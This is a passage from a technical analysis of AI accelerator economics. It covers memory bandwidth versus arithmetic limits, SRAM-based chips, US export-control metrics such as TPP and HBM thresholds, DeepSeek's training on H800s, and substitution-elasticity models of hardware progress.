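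Placing experts on different chips also adds communication. The larger version of DeepSeek-V4 performs 6,144 operations for each byte sent, so a chip can hide the transfers behind its arithmetic if its link ridge point is below 6,144 FLOP per byte. At 8 bits over NVLink, the H100 (4,400) and the B200 (5,000) are below this threshold, but the Rubin (11,700) isn't. At its full 8-bit speed, the Rubin would need almost twice as long for the transfers as for the arithmetic. This matters for training and for reading prompts, since chips rarely get near their peak arithmetic speed in decode.

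DeepSeek's fused kernel hides the transfers by computing on one group of experts while the data for the next group are still arriving. It ran 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as strong unfused versions, and up to 1.96 times as fast in settings such as reinforcement learning, where batches can be small.

### Separate machines for prefill and decode

Running prefill and decode on separate machines lets an operator use chips with more arithmetic throughput for prompts and chips with more memory bandwidth for replies. It also stops long prompts from delaying other users' replies, but it doesn't reduce the bytes per token.

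The operator has to move the cache between the machines. For Llama 3 70B at 8 bits, the cache for a 10,000-token prompt is 1.64 GB, which takes 33 milliseconds to send over a 50 GB/s network, compared with 0.77 seconds for the prompt's arithmetic. V4.1-Flash's cache would take 0.2 milliseconds. The larger drawback is that the decode machines can no longer use their idle arithmetic units to process prompts.

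### Chips that hold the model in SRAM

Groq and Cerebras designed chips that keep the model in SRAM. 虎嗅网's *Cerebras上市市值600亿美元，晶圆级芯片对赌蒸馏速度* (2026) reports that Cerebras's WSE-3, a single chip the size of a dinner plate, has 44 GB of SRAM with a bandwidth of 21,000 TB/s. That is about 1,100 times the bandwidth of a Rubin's HBM.

Capacity is the main problem. At 4 bits per weight, 44 GB holds 88 billion weights and leaves no room for caches, and V4.1-Flash's main network would need seven of these chips. Ma and Patterson say SRAM-only designs are insufficient and point out that both companies later had to add external DRAM.

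虎嗅网 also criticises the WSE-3's slow 150 GB/s link to other chips. This seems less serious if each chip holds a block of consecutive layers, because a token's activations (8,192 two-byte numbers) would take only 0.1 microseconds to send. Splitting single layers over several chips would need much more traffic.

Investors and customers have nevertheless returned to SRAM. In December 2025, Nvidia paid $20 billion to license Groq's technology and hired Groq's founder. The resulting product, Groq 3 LPX, was in full production by August 2026, according to CBINEWS's *英伟达专用推理加速器Groq 3 LPX全面投产，为AI智能体提速* (2026). Cerebras signed a contract with OpenAI worth more than $10 billion and went public in May 2026, and was at one point valued at $60 billion. Its shares rose another 17% in November on higher revenue and a deal with Microsoft (Wheatley, *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras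 Systems stock*, 2026).

The LPX is an add-on to Nvidia's Rubin racks. The GPUs process the context, and up to 256 Groq chips per rack handle decode. In a test by Artificial Analysis, the system generated 3,400 tokens per second with Gemma 4 31B, a Google model, at a context of 100,000 tokens. Without speculative decoding, reading 31 billion 8-bit weights for each token at that speed would take 105 TB/s, more than five times the bandwidth of a Rubin GPU.

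This success is consistent with Ma and Patterson's argument about capacity. If each Groq chip has about 512 MB, like the SRAM chip that Davies and colleagues modelled, a full LPX rack holds about 131 GB. A rack of 72 Rubin GPUs holds 20,700 GB, so Nvidia is using SRAM for speed and the GPUs for capacity. In Davies and colleagues' simulations of a small model with short contexts, SRAM designs reached speeds that HBM designs could not, but were nearly ten times less cost-effective at ordinary speeds.

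虎嗅网 describes Cerebras's market value as a bet on distillation, the training of small models to imitate large ones. In its optimistic scenario, a model with 120 billion weights matches today's trillion-weight models within a year. Even that model would need 60 GB at 4 bits per weight, and therefore two WSE-3s.

### Other hardware

Ma and Patterson recommend several further changes, most of which are not yet in AI data centres. The gains are their rough estimates.

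| Remedy | Gain | Main drawback | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth flash | 10× the capacity of HBM | Slow to start reading, wears out when written | In development |
| Processors on the memory chip | 5–10× the bandwidth per watt | Data must be in pieces of 32–64 MB | A few chips built, hard to program |
| Processors on a separate chip nearby | 2–5× the bandwidth per watt | Less bandwidth than on the memory chip | Some products for ordinary DRAM |
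| Processors under the HBM stack | 2–3× less power | Heat | Proposed |
| Network switches that add up results | Fewer hops per exchange | Helps only with communication | Shipping |

High-bandwidth flash is flash memory stacked like the DRAM in HBM. Each stack would hold 512 GB, compared with 48 GB for an HBM stack, and deliver the same 1.6 TB/s. Reading a full stack would take about 0.3 seconds, so a model that filled it and needed every byte for each token would generate only about three tokens per second. The flash would suit rarely used experts in a mixture-of-experts model, or a large collection of documents. Storing a KV cache there would wear out the flash, because the cache is written to with every token.

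Putting processors on the memory chip gives the most bandwidth, but a 70 GB model would have to be cut into more than a thousand pieces. A separate chip next to the memory can work on pieces of 16 to 32 GB, so Ma and Patterson prefer this design for data centres. Davies and colleagues modelled a 3D version, with the memory directly on top of the processor, that had 30 TB/s of bandwidth but only 36 GB of capacity. It would be hard to cool, but designers could run the processor slowly because decode needs little arithmetic.

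Switches that add partial results can cut the waiting time a good deal. In Erdil's simple model, each exchange between 16 H100s takes six hops, and one user gets 310 tokens per second. If every chip sent its result to one switch and got the sum back, the exchange would take two hops. At one microsecond per hop, the speed would rise to about 510 tokens per second.

Optical links carry high bandwidth farther than copper. Data centres already use fibre between racks, and using it for the fast links within a group of chips could connect more chips at full speed. But light in fibre takes about five nanoseconds per metre, and converting signals to light and back adds delay. Optics therefore help more with bandwidth over distance than with the latency that limits a single user.

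### How much less data a token needs than in 2023

Comparing two DeepSeek models gives an idea of the combined gain from software and model design. V1, from 2023, is a dense model with 67 billion weights at 16 bits each. The table's figures for V4.1-Flash are based on the assumption that each weight in its main network takes up 4 bits. Some probably take up more, so the gains are slightly too high. The server has 1.5 TB of memory, about as much as eight B200s.

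| Bytes read per token | V1 | V4.1-Flash | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user, short context | 134 GB | 8 GB | 17× |
| 35 users, 100,000 tokens each | 43 GB | 8 GB | 5× |
| As above, but 1,000 users for V4.1-Flash | 43 GB | 0.37 GB | 120× |

With V1, the server's memory is full at 35 users. V4.1-Flash's caches are so small that the same server has room for thousands of users, and most of the gain comes from sharing the weights among them. With only 35 users, V4.1-Flash's larger set of weights offsets much of the saving from its smaller caches.

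Speculative decoding could add another factor of 1.9 to 3.0 if Beam's results carry over, bringing the total to about 30 to 50 times for one user with a short context and 200 to 350 times for a busy server with long ones. The upper end is optimistic because arithmetic would be close to setting the limit again. With 1,000 users and six tokens per check, eight B200s running at peak rates would need 5.3 milliseconds for the arithmetic on weights and 5.7 milliseconds for memory access.

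For comparison, memory bandwidth per GPU rose 5.7× from the H100 to the Rubin. Software and model design have therefore probably contributed more than hardware to long-context performance since 2023. But DeepSeek has worked unusually hard on its cache, and most frontier developers don't publish details of theirs. An operator that keeps an existing model and adds only lower precision and speculative decoding might get a 4- to 12-fold improvement.

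These gains come in steps. The cache format is part of how a model works, so a 4-fold or 20-fold reduction usually arrives with a new model, though *Towards Economical Inference* describes a method for converting existing models to latent attention. Speculative decoding also began with a large step, but improvements to it are now much smaller. *Give the Drafter a Second Chance to Guess* reports speed-ups of 3.5 to 9.2% over the previous method.

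Few of these steps can be repeated many times. Going from 4 bits per weight to 1 would save at most another factor of four. Another 437-fold reduction in the cache, as large as the one from V1 to V4.1-Flash, would leave two bytes per token, which isn't quite enough to identify a token in a vocabulary of around 130,000. According to 虎嗅网, SRAM density didn't improve between the 5- and 3-nanometre generations of chip manufacturing. Developers can keep making experts sparser, but that reduces arithmetic while requiring even more memory.

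## What export controls show about the choice of metric

Since 2022 the US government has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Officials had to set numerical thresholds for what counts as a powerful chip, and Nvidia then designed chips that stayed just below them. This makes the controls a practical test of hardware metrics, because Nvidia did not have to reduce any aspect of performance that had no threshold.

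### From links to total processing performance

The first thresholds come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The bureau is the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports of sensitive technology. A chip needed a licence for China if it met both of these conditions:

- Its bits per operation multiplied by its trillions of operations per second came to at least 4,800.
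- It could exchange at least 600 GB/s with other chips, adding both directions.

Traffic to and from memory did not count. Nvidia's A100 was just over the threshold, with a score of 4,992 and 600 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth.

The export controls covered only chips that met both conditions, so lowering either number was enough to avoid them. Nvidia made the H800, which kept the H100's full arithmetic speed in the formats used for AI but had its NVLink bandwidth cut from 900 to 400 GB/s.

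A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) wrote that some chips outside the rule could train AI models nearly as well as the ones it covered. It dropped the link threshold, which CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, notes was the one Nvidia had designed its Chinese chips around. (In the same document the bureau told a commenter that it was keeping the link threshold, but the new text of the control doesn't contain one.)

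The new measure was total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulates per second × bits per number

Specification sheets count a multiply-accumulate as two operations, so TPP is the dense peak in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits. The H100 does 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives 15,832. At 8 bits it does twice as many, so the result is the same. If the formats give different results, the highest counts. The Rubin's result is 64,000 at 16 bits and 140,000 at 8 or 4 bits, so its TPP is 140,000. Epoch AI's newer price-performance series adjusts for number format in the same way.

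The 2022 measure was meant to do the same thing, but companies complained that there were several ways to calculate it and that "operations" had no agreed definition. The measure used the bit length of the widest input or output. Tensor Cores often multiply 8-bit numbers and add up the products at 32 bits, so a literal reading could have quadrupled a chip's score. TPP uses the bit length of only the inputs to the multiplication.

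The 2023 rule also introduced performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic silicon in square millimetres. Without it, a buyer could have replaced one restricted chip with several small ones. The H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres and a density of 19.4. The rule had two tiers:

| | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Upper tier | 4,800 or more | any |
| | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
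| Lower tier | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

Exporters could send data-centre chips in the lower tier to China after notifying the bureau. If Nvidia had cut an H100 into nine equal chips, each would have had a TPP of about 1,760 and still been in the upper tier because of its density. If it had cut the H100 into ten, each chip would have had a TPP just below 1,600 and been free of the control, although the buyer would have had to connect ten chips.

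Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9, just below the limits in both parts of the lower tier. Nvidia cut its arithmetic throughput to 15% of the H100's but gave it 4 TB/s of memory bandwidth, 19% more than the H100, and the full 900 GB/s of NVLink. The 2023 rule did not limit memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth.

### Adding memory to the rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security first set a threshold for memory in December 2024, in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). Its reasoning was the memory-wall argument. The rule restricted any HBM stack with more than 2 GB/s of bandwidth per square millimetre, which covered every stack then in production. As with TPP, dividing by area kept buyers from evading the rule with a larger number of smaller stacks.

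But this control applied only to HBM sold separately. The bureau still assessed HBM already packaged with a processor by the processor's TPP and performance density. A Chinese company could therefore buy an H20 with HBM stacks attached, even though it needed a licence to buy the stacks alone.

This ended on 9 April 2025. According to a filing by Nvidia, the government told the company that it now needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip matching its "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". The government used a product as the benchmark instead of a published number. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia writes off $5.5 billion in GPUs* reported that the government had also restricted AMD's MI308.

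In a single quarter, Nvidia reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales and took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold H20s and purchase commitments (Nvidia, 2025). The sales show that Chinese buyers were willing to spend billions on a chip with 15% of the H100's TPP. They don't prove that these buyers preferred the H20's balance of memory and arithmetic, because the buyers had few alternatives.

The policy then loosened. In July 2025 the administration signalled it might allow H20 sales after all, according to Fortune (2025). In December President Trump announced that Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X could go to China for a 25% fee, according to the legal news site JD Supra.

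The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January with two thresholds, a TPP below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. Exporters still need a licence for chips below both, but the bureau considers each application on its merits instead of presuming that it will refuse. This applies only to exports from the United States to customers in China and Macau. Among other conditions, an independent American laboratory has to check the chips' specifications, and the exporter has to show that American customers won't face delays.

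Officials evidently chose the thresholds to fit existing products. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* puts the H200 at a TPP of 15,832 and a memory bandwidth of 4.8 TB/s, and the MI325X at 20,800 and 6 TB/s. The B200 exceeds both thresholds, at about 36,000 and 8 TB/s.

A chip with half the processing performance and memory bandwidth of a B200 would be below both limits, at 18,000 and 4 TB/s. But the new policy covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when the bureau published it, and exports of a chip to China can't exceed half of its American sales. A chip designed specially for China, like the H800 or the H20, would therefore not qualify.

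### The H800 and the H20 at work

The table compares the two chips with the H100 on the earlier examples. The inference rows use the 70-billion-weight model at 8 bits, and the training rows use the 121-billion-weight model at 16 bits. All figures assume peak rates, and the decode figures leave out communication.

| | H100 | H800 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a 10,000-token prompt, one chip | 0.77 s | 0.77 s | 5.2 s |
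| Decode for one user with a short context, one chip | 48 tokens/s | 48 tokens/s | 57 tokens/s |
| Decode on a full eight-GPU server, 10,000-token contexts | 14,560 tokens/s | 14,560 tokens/s | 14,250 tokens/s |
| Arithmetic for one training update | 0.75 s | 0.75 s | 5.0 s |
| NVLink traffic for one training update | 0.16 s | 0.35 s | 0.16 s |

The H800's slower links more than double the time for NVLink traffic, but that time is still less than half the time for arithmetic, so the two can overlap. In this example the H800 trains as fast as the H100, which fits the bureau's 2023 conclusion. It would fall behind in runs that send more data over NVLink, and somewhat in decode with large batches.

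The H20 takes almost seven times as long as the H100 to read a prompt or train a model, as its TPP suggests, but it writes replies faster for a single user. On a full server, the two chips produce about the same output, because the H20 has so little computing power that it reaches its arithmetic limit at about 116 users. With contexts of 100,000 tokens, memory is the limit again, and a full H20 server produces about 22% more than an H100 server.

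The 2023 thresholds were meant to restrict chips for training, but reinforcement learning has since made decode part of training. In the later stage of the larger *CantoneseLLM v2* model, generating answers took 87% of the time. If that share held and memory bandwidth alone limited generation, an H20 would take about 1.6 times as long as an H100 for each step, rather than the 6.7 times expected from TPP.

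### How DeepSeek worked with slower links

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. Its technical report gives a total of 2.79 million GPU-hours, or a little under two months of training and about $5.6 million at $2 per GPU-hour. These figures leave out earlier research and experiments.

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so its training involves a lot of traffic between chips. DeepSeek's engineers avoided tensor parallelism during training because it depends heavily on NVLink. They spread each layer's experts over eight servers but let each token use experts on at most four of them. Each token therefore crossed the slow network between servers no more than four times per layer, and NVLink carried it to the right GPUs within each server.

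Even so, the communication between servers took about as long as the arithmetic. The engineers wrote a schedule that overlapped the two, but on the H800 the GPU itself has to manage much of the data transfer. They set aside 20 of its 132 processing blocks, or about 15%, for this. None of this loss appears in the H800's TPP, which is the same as the H100's.

Training was still fairly efficient. V3 uses 37 billion weights per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so pretraining took about 3.3×10^24 FLOP. Over 2.66 million GPU-hours, that is about 35% of the H800's 16-bit peak, not far below Meta's 38 to 43% for Llama 3.1 405B on H100s. The comparison overstates DeepSeek's efficiency, because V3 did most of its multiplications at 8 bits, where the peak is twice as high. But it suggests that careful engineering can make up for much of a cut in link bandwidth, at least for a model designed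 for the lower bandwidth.

DeepSeek's engineers published recommendations for chip makers in the technical report and, the next year, in a paper on V3's hardware. They asked for a separate processor to handle communication, to free the GPU's arithmetic units for arithmetic, and for a single network to replace the separate systems within and between servers. They also wanted more precise addition in 8-bit calculations, lower network latency and more memory bandwidth, but higher peak FLOP/s was not among their main requests.

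They also calculated that if V3's experts are spread over GPUs connected at 50 GB/s, the exchange of data alone limits decode to about 67 tokens per second for each user. At the 900 GB/s of a 72-GPU Blackwell rack, the limit would be about 1,200.

### Comparing the candidate metrics

The next table shows how much the choice of metric changes the ranking of chips. The last two rows again use the 70-billion-weight model at 8 bits.

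| Metric | H20 relative to H100 | Rubin relative to H100 | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak FLOP/s, 16-bit | 0.15× | 4.0× | Smaller formats, memory, links |
| TPP | 0.15× | 8.8× | Memory, links |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.2× | 5.7× | Arithmetic, links |
| Prompt tokens per second | 0.15× | 8.8× | Other models and tasks |
| Output tokens per second, one user | 1.2× | 5.7× | Other models and tasks |

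TPP improves on FLOP/s because it gives credit for smaller formats without counting a 4-bit operation as equal to a 16-bit one. But it still measures peak arithmetic, so it works well for pretraining and processing prompts but badly for decode.

Memory bandwidth has the opposite strengths, and it also depends on what counts as memory. The 2026 rule counts only DRAM, and Groq's first chip uses only SRAM, so the chip's DRAM bandwidth is zero. With a TPP of about 6,000, it is below both thresholds, even though its memory bandwidth is over ten times the DRAM limit.

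Tokens per dollar or per watt on a fixed model come closest to what a buyer wants to know, because they reflect arithmetic, memory, links and software together. The results still depend on the task. An H20 is rated at 400 watts and an H100 at 700, so per watt the H20 processes prompts at 26% of the H100's rate but generates replies for one user at about twice the H100's rate. The results also change with every software update, and the seller can change tokens per dollar by changing the price, so a regulator could hardly use either measure as a legal limit.

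### One number or several

The problem gets worse as chips become more varied. Peak FLOP/s leaves out differences in utilization, and an operation isn't quite a standard unit. The Korean company FuriosaAI builds a chip around tensor contractions, a more general form of matrix multiplication that can reuse more data. Each multiplication is the same as on a GPU, but the chip may get closer to its peak FLOP/s.

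The main limit also depends on the chip's design. For example, a GPU is limited mainly by memory bandwidth and an SRAM chip by memory capacity. If SRAM chips overcame their capacity limit, their useful output could rise suddenly, and a trend fitted to GPUs would not predict it. This is an argument for tracking each type of chip separately, along with its bottlenecks in design, manufacturing and use, instead of fitting one trend to all chips.

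The main advantage of a simple metric is that people can agree on it. An exporter has to know before shipping whether a chip needs a licence, and a laboratory has to be able to check. Even the 2022 measure, the product of two numbers, caused so much confusion that the bureau considered publishing a practical guide before deciding to simplify the calculation. A separate model for each architecture would require far more judgement, and companies would dispute the results. Simple metrics also allow comparisons with chips from decades ago, which nobody will test on a modern language model.

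A simple metric is less risky for forecasters than for regulators, because chipmakers may design chips to stay below a regulatory limit but have no reason to design around a forecast. Forecasts can still be wrong if the metric doesn't measure what limits the workload.

For GPUs and similar chips, a short list of specifications seems the best compromise. A roofline that combines peak arithmetic, memory bandwidth and link bandwidth is enough to work out most of the strengths and weaknesses of the H800 and the H20. Adding memory capacity would also capture the main weakness of SRAM chips, provided the bandwidth figure is for the memory that holds the weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security has moved in this direction. Its 2026 thresholds use two numbers, but applicants must also report the chip's interconnect bandwidth, packaged memory capacity and peak power consumption.

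## When the slowest-improving input sets the pace

The price of arithmetic has fallen faster than the price of memory bandwidth, so the price-performance of a whole system should improve at a rate between the two. That rate depends on how easily one can replace the other, which economists call the elasticity of substitution and measure for inputs such as machines and workers.

### Fixed proportions

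Suppose each token takes a operations and b bytes of memory traffic, and neither can replace the other. A system with F operations and M bytes per second then produces

output = min(F/a, M/b)

This is the roofline, counted in tokens instead of FLOP. For the 70-billion-weight model with 10,000-token contexts and very large batches, each token requires 166 billion operations (a) and 1.64 GB of memory traffic (b). An H100's arithmetic would allow about 11,900 tokens per second, but its memory bandwidth allows only about 2,040. Gholami and colleagues measured two-year growth of 3.0× in arithmetic and 1.6× in bandwidth. If both improve at those rates, output rises 1.6× in two years.

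Workloads limited by arithmetic today would speed up by the full 3.0× at first, but their margin over the memory limit would shrink by a factor of 1.9 every two years. The training batch described earlier gave each H100 more than 50 times as many tokens as it needed to keep its arithmetic units busy. At these rates, that margin would last about 12 years.

### Partial substitution

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, use a more general formula for capital and labour. Applied to arithmetic and bandwidth, it is

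output = (w × F^ρ + (1 − w) × M^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

F and M are now measured relative to their starting values, w is the weight on arithmetic, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. If bandwidth becomes 1% more expensive relative to arithmetic, buyers use about σ% less of it per unit of arithmetic.

The table shows how output grows with equal weights when arithmetic grows 3.0× and bandwidth 1.6× every two years.

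| Elasticity | After 2 years | After 10 years | Long-run growth per 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1.6× | 10× | 1.6× |
| 0.5 | 2.1× | 20× | 1.6× |
| 1 | 2.2× | 50× | 2.2× |
| 2 | 2.2× | 89× | 3.0× |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 2.3× | 127× | 3.0× |

When the elasticity is below one, ρ is negative, so the arithmetic term F^ρ shrinks towards zero as F grows. At an elasticity of 0.5, the formula becomes 1 ÷ (0.5/F + 0.5/M). Even infinite arithmetic would give an output of only 2M, and output could then grow only as fast as bandwidth. When the elasticity is above one, the faster-growing input sets the pace instead.

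Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call inputs with an elasticity below one "weak links". In one of their economic scenarios, machines never take over a small set of tasks. Long-run growth falls to the slow rate at which people improve at those tasks, and wages become nearly all of national income. Jones notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than one did in the 1970s, but its user isn't 100 million times more productive.

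The results for elasticities from 0.5 upwards are almost the same after two years but differ sixfold after ten. Long-range forecasts therefore depend heavily on the elasticity, but it is hard to estimate from a short record of performance.

### Amdahl's law

The computer architect Gene Amdahl described a similar limit in 1967. If a fraction p of a program's running time becomes s times faster and the rest doesn't change, then

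speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

When p is 80%, the program can never become more than five times faster, however large s is.

Amdahl's law is the constant-elasticity formula with an elasticity of 0.5. If a chip can't overlap arithmetic with data transfer, the two times add up. If each takes half the total, making arithmetic 3.0× faster and transfers 1.6× faster speeds up the program by 1 ÷ (0.5/3.0 + 0.5/1.6), or 2.1×, as in the table. With perfect overlap, only the longer time counts, which corresponds to fixed proportions, or an elasticity of 0. Real chips partly overlap the two, so the elasticity for an unchanged program is probably between 0 and 0.5.

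*Balancing a Design* (Hillis, 1987), by the computer designer Danny Hillis, is about how engineers should divide a budget between parts with different costs. In one example, a megabit per second costs $1 within a circuit board and $10 between boards, and an engineer with $11 wants to minimise the total time for a bit to make both trips. Buying equal speeds takes 2 microseconds, and so does spending equal amounts. Splitting the money in proportion to the square roots of the costs, with $2.64 spent within the board and $8.36 between boards, reduces the total to 1.57 microseconds.

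The equal-speeds rule suits an elasticity of 0, the square-root rule 0.5 and the equal-spending rule 1. Hillis cites the computer architect Gordon Bell for the equal-spending rule. Bell held that a computer's power is roughly proportional to its processing speed times its memory size, so about half its cost should go to each.

*Modernizing Amdahl's Law* adds memory to the law in another way. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) considers a designer who gives a share x of a chip's resources to specialised arithmetic units. Their advantage over programmable hardware is

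effective advantage = R ÷ (1 + γ × R × x)

where R is the peak advantage and γ measures how much memory holds the units back. If γ is 0.1 and x is one half, raising R from 20 to 200 raises the effective advantage only from 10 to 18, and no value of R can raise it above 20. The better specialised arithmetic gets, the less a further improvement is worth.

### A worked example

A hypothetical system costs $100, half for arithmetic and half for bandwidth. Every two years, the cost of arithmetic falls by a factor of 3.0 and the cost of bandwidth by a factor of 1.6. (These are Gholami and colleagues' rates of performance growth, treated here as rates of cost decline.) The buyer needs arithmetic and bandwidth in fixed proportions and wants the same performance from each new system.

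| Year | Arithmetic | Bandwidth | Total | Bandwidth's share | Improvement since two years before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50.0 | $50.0 | $100.0 | 50% | |
| 2 | $16.7 | $31.3 | $47.9 | 65% | 2.1× |
| 4 | $5.6 | $19.5 | $25.1 | 78% | 1.9× |
| 6 | $1.9 | $12.2 | $14.1 | 87% | 1.8× |
| 8 | $0.6 | $7.6 | $8.2 | 93% | 1.7× |
| 10 | $0.2 | $4.8 | $5.0 | 96% | 1.7× |

The system improves 2.1× in the first two years, less than arithmetic but more than bandwidth, because the buyer can spend the money saved on arithmetic on bandwidth instead. Each further shift helps less, since there is less arithmetic spending left to cut. After ten years, arithmetic is 243 times cheaper but the system is only 20 times cheaper, so a forecast based on FLOP/s per dollar would have overstated the system's improvement by a factor of 12.

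Bandwidth's share of spending can indicate the elasticity of substitution. Over the first two years, that share would rise from 50% to 65% if the elasticity were 0, and to 58% if it were 0.5. It would stay at 50% if the elasticity were 1 and fall to 35% if it were 2. When an input's relative price and its share of spending both rise, the inputs are probably complements.

### What AI chips cost to make

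Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together spent about $22 billion on components for their AI chips in 2024 and $52 billion in 2025. HBM accounted for roughly $20 billion of the increase. The table shows each component's share of spending. The range in brackets shows how much that share changes when only that component's cost varies.

| Component | First quarter of 2024 | Fourth quarter of 2025 |
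|---|---|---|
| Memory (HBM) | 52% (48–56%) | 63% (60–67%) |
| Packaging | 19% (14–24%) | 15% (11–19%) |
| Logic | 14% (12–17%) | 13% (10–16%) |
| Other parts | 15% (13–18%) | 10% (8–10%) |

Epoch's data match the example only loosely. Memory's share rose almost as much as bandwidth's did in the example, but there the whole increase came from arithmetic's share. In Epoch's data, the share of logic, the silicon that does the arithmetic, barely changed, and memory's gain came mostly from the shares of packaging and the other parts. Spending on memory relative to logic rose by about 30% over seven quarters, while the example implies a rise of 73% over the same period.

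Chips also came with more memory, which Epoch AI considers the reason for the shift. Nvidia's B300 has 288 GB of HBM, compared with 141 GB on the H200. Some of this spending added capacity but not bandwidth. The B300 has 50% more memory than the B200 but the same 8 TB/s of bandwidth. Part of the rising share therefore reflects longer contexts and larger models rather than slow progress in bandwidth.

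Scarcity can also raise memory's share. Epoch AI's estimate uses assumed prices per gigabyte for each generation of HBM, so price rises within a generation are unlikely to explain much of the trend. But newer generations may have been expensive partly because they were scarce.

Scarcity matters more for 2026, which the data don't cover. Ganglani (2026), in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*, reports that SK Hynix, a Korean memory maker, earned an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won on revenue of 104.6 trillion in the third quarter. Its margin across all products was therefore 80%, which means its prices were far above its costs. The market research firm IDC (2026) attributes the shortage mainly to demand from AI, but also to "deliberate supply discipline" by the largest producers. Memory's share of chip costs has probably risen again, but a rise caused by scarcity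 is weak evidence of how fast the technology improves.

The shares also cover only the cost of making the chip. Epoch AI estimates that the components of an H200 cost $3,480, while its predecessor, the H100, sold for about $34,000 in 2022. Even if memory were two thirds of the component cost, it would be only about 7% of such a price, and most of the rest would be Nvidia's margin. The estimates leave out networking equipment and the data centre, so they can't show whether links between servers account for a growing share of spending.

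Even so, each component's share of spending shows where lower prices would help. By Amdahl's reasoning, if logic became free and nothing else changed, a dollar of component spending would buy only 15% more chips. If the price of HBM halved instead, it would buy 46% more. Trammell and Korinek reason similarly about natural resources, which they don't expect to hold back growth soon because resources make up less than 5% of the economy and that share isn't clearly rising. Memory's share of chip costs is far larger and has been growing.

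### How the shortage moved

A chip needs logic, memory and packaging in nearly fixed amounts, so the scarcest of the three limits how many chips companies can make. Epoch AI estimated the share of the world's supply of each input that the four American designers used, and these shares show which input was scarcest.

| Quarter | Packaging | HBM |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth of 2024 | 98% | 64% |
| First of 2025 | 99% | 85% |
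| Third of 2025 | 86% | 92% |
| Fourth of 2025 | 84% | 97% |

Packaging, the step that joins the logic to the memory, was the bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips and also does this packaging, raised its packaging capacity from about 39,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to about 66,000 a year later, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) became the scarcer component.

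The 64% figure for HBM overstates how plentiful memory was in 2024. Chinese companies were stockpiling before American export controls took effect, and Samsung alone shipped them an estimated 7 million stacks that December. The controls then freed some of this supply for American designers.

Advanced logic constrained the four designers less than HBM did. They used only about 10 to 12% of the world's advanced logic production in 2025 (Epoch's publications differ on the figure), and could get more by outbidding makers of phones and computers. By late 2025 they were already using nearly all the HBM, so they could get more only from new production, which memory makers can add by converting some of their ordinary DRAM lines. CSIS's *The United States' Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* reports that SK Hynix has gone furthest in this, at the expense of ordinary DRAM.

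In May 2026, Epoch AI expected the HBM shortage to last through 2027 and the supply of advanced logic to tighten as Nvidia's Rubin moved to TSMC's 3-nanometre process. In June, TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, described bottlenecks in power, chip capacity, equipment and upstream suppliers (Chen, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand is straining entire supply chain, not just chipmakers*). By September, TSMC's 3-nanometre and 2-nanometre logic and its advanced packaging were all in short supply (Chen, 2026, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*).

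SK Hynix now says the memory shortage could last through 2030. The company sells capacity years in advance, so it benefits if customers believe this, but customers have already signed long-term agreements for more than half of its 2027 and 2028 production.

TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* calls logic and memory "perfect complements" and attributes the shortages to this. That is roughly true for a chip already in production. But the scarce component changed within a year, because one company could nearly double its packaging capacity in that time. A shortage is therefore good evidence of what limits chip production now, but not of what will improve slowest over a decade.

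### Objections to the model

Designers can change the ratio of arithmetic to bandwidth, and the worked example allows for this because the buyer spends a growing share on bandwidth. On most chips, however, arithmetic has grown faster than bandwidth. From Nvidia's A100 to its B200, 16-bit arithmetic grew about 7× and memory bandwidth about 4×, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). The SRAM chips from Groq and Cerebras are the main exceptions.

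A stronger version of the objection is that progress follows demand. Trammell and Korinek note that when one input holds back output, technology that makes more of that input tends to be the most profitable to develop. Something like this has happened with memory. *Memory Bandwidth and System Balance in HPC Systems* (2016), a talk on supercomputers, explains that processor makers knew bandwidth limited performance, so they didn't let it fall behind too quickly. GPUs needed two new kinds of memory in a row to keep up, including HBM, and the changes raised their cost. The Rubin's doubled pins are a more recent case. The growth rates in the example are therefore not constant, and the slower one may rise once enough money depends on it.

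Buyers can also add chips, but doubling the number of chips doubles the arithmetic as well as the total bandwidth. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) describes this as a mandatory purchase, because an operator who needs more memory has to buy the arithmetic that comes with it.

The extra arithmetic capacity is cheap to make, since logic is only 13% of component costs, but the operator pays the full price of each chip. Beyond a certain number of chips, adding more also doesn't speed up a single user's reply, as the decode examples showed.

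Older machines had the same problem. *Cost-Effective Clustering* describes the design of a computer cluster for physics simulations at a time when processors came in many speeds but only a few networks were available. A design that relied on the network's peak bandwidth would almost certainly have left the processors waiting for data, wasting the money spent on extra arithmetic capacity.

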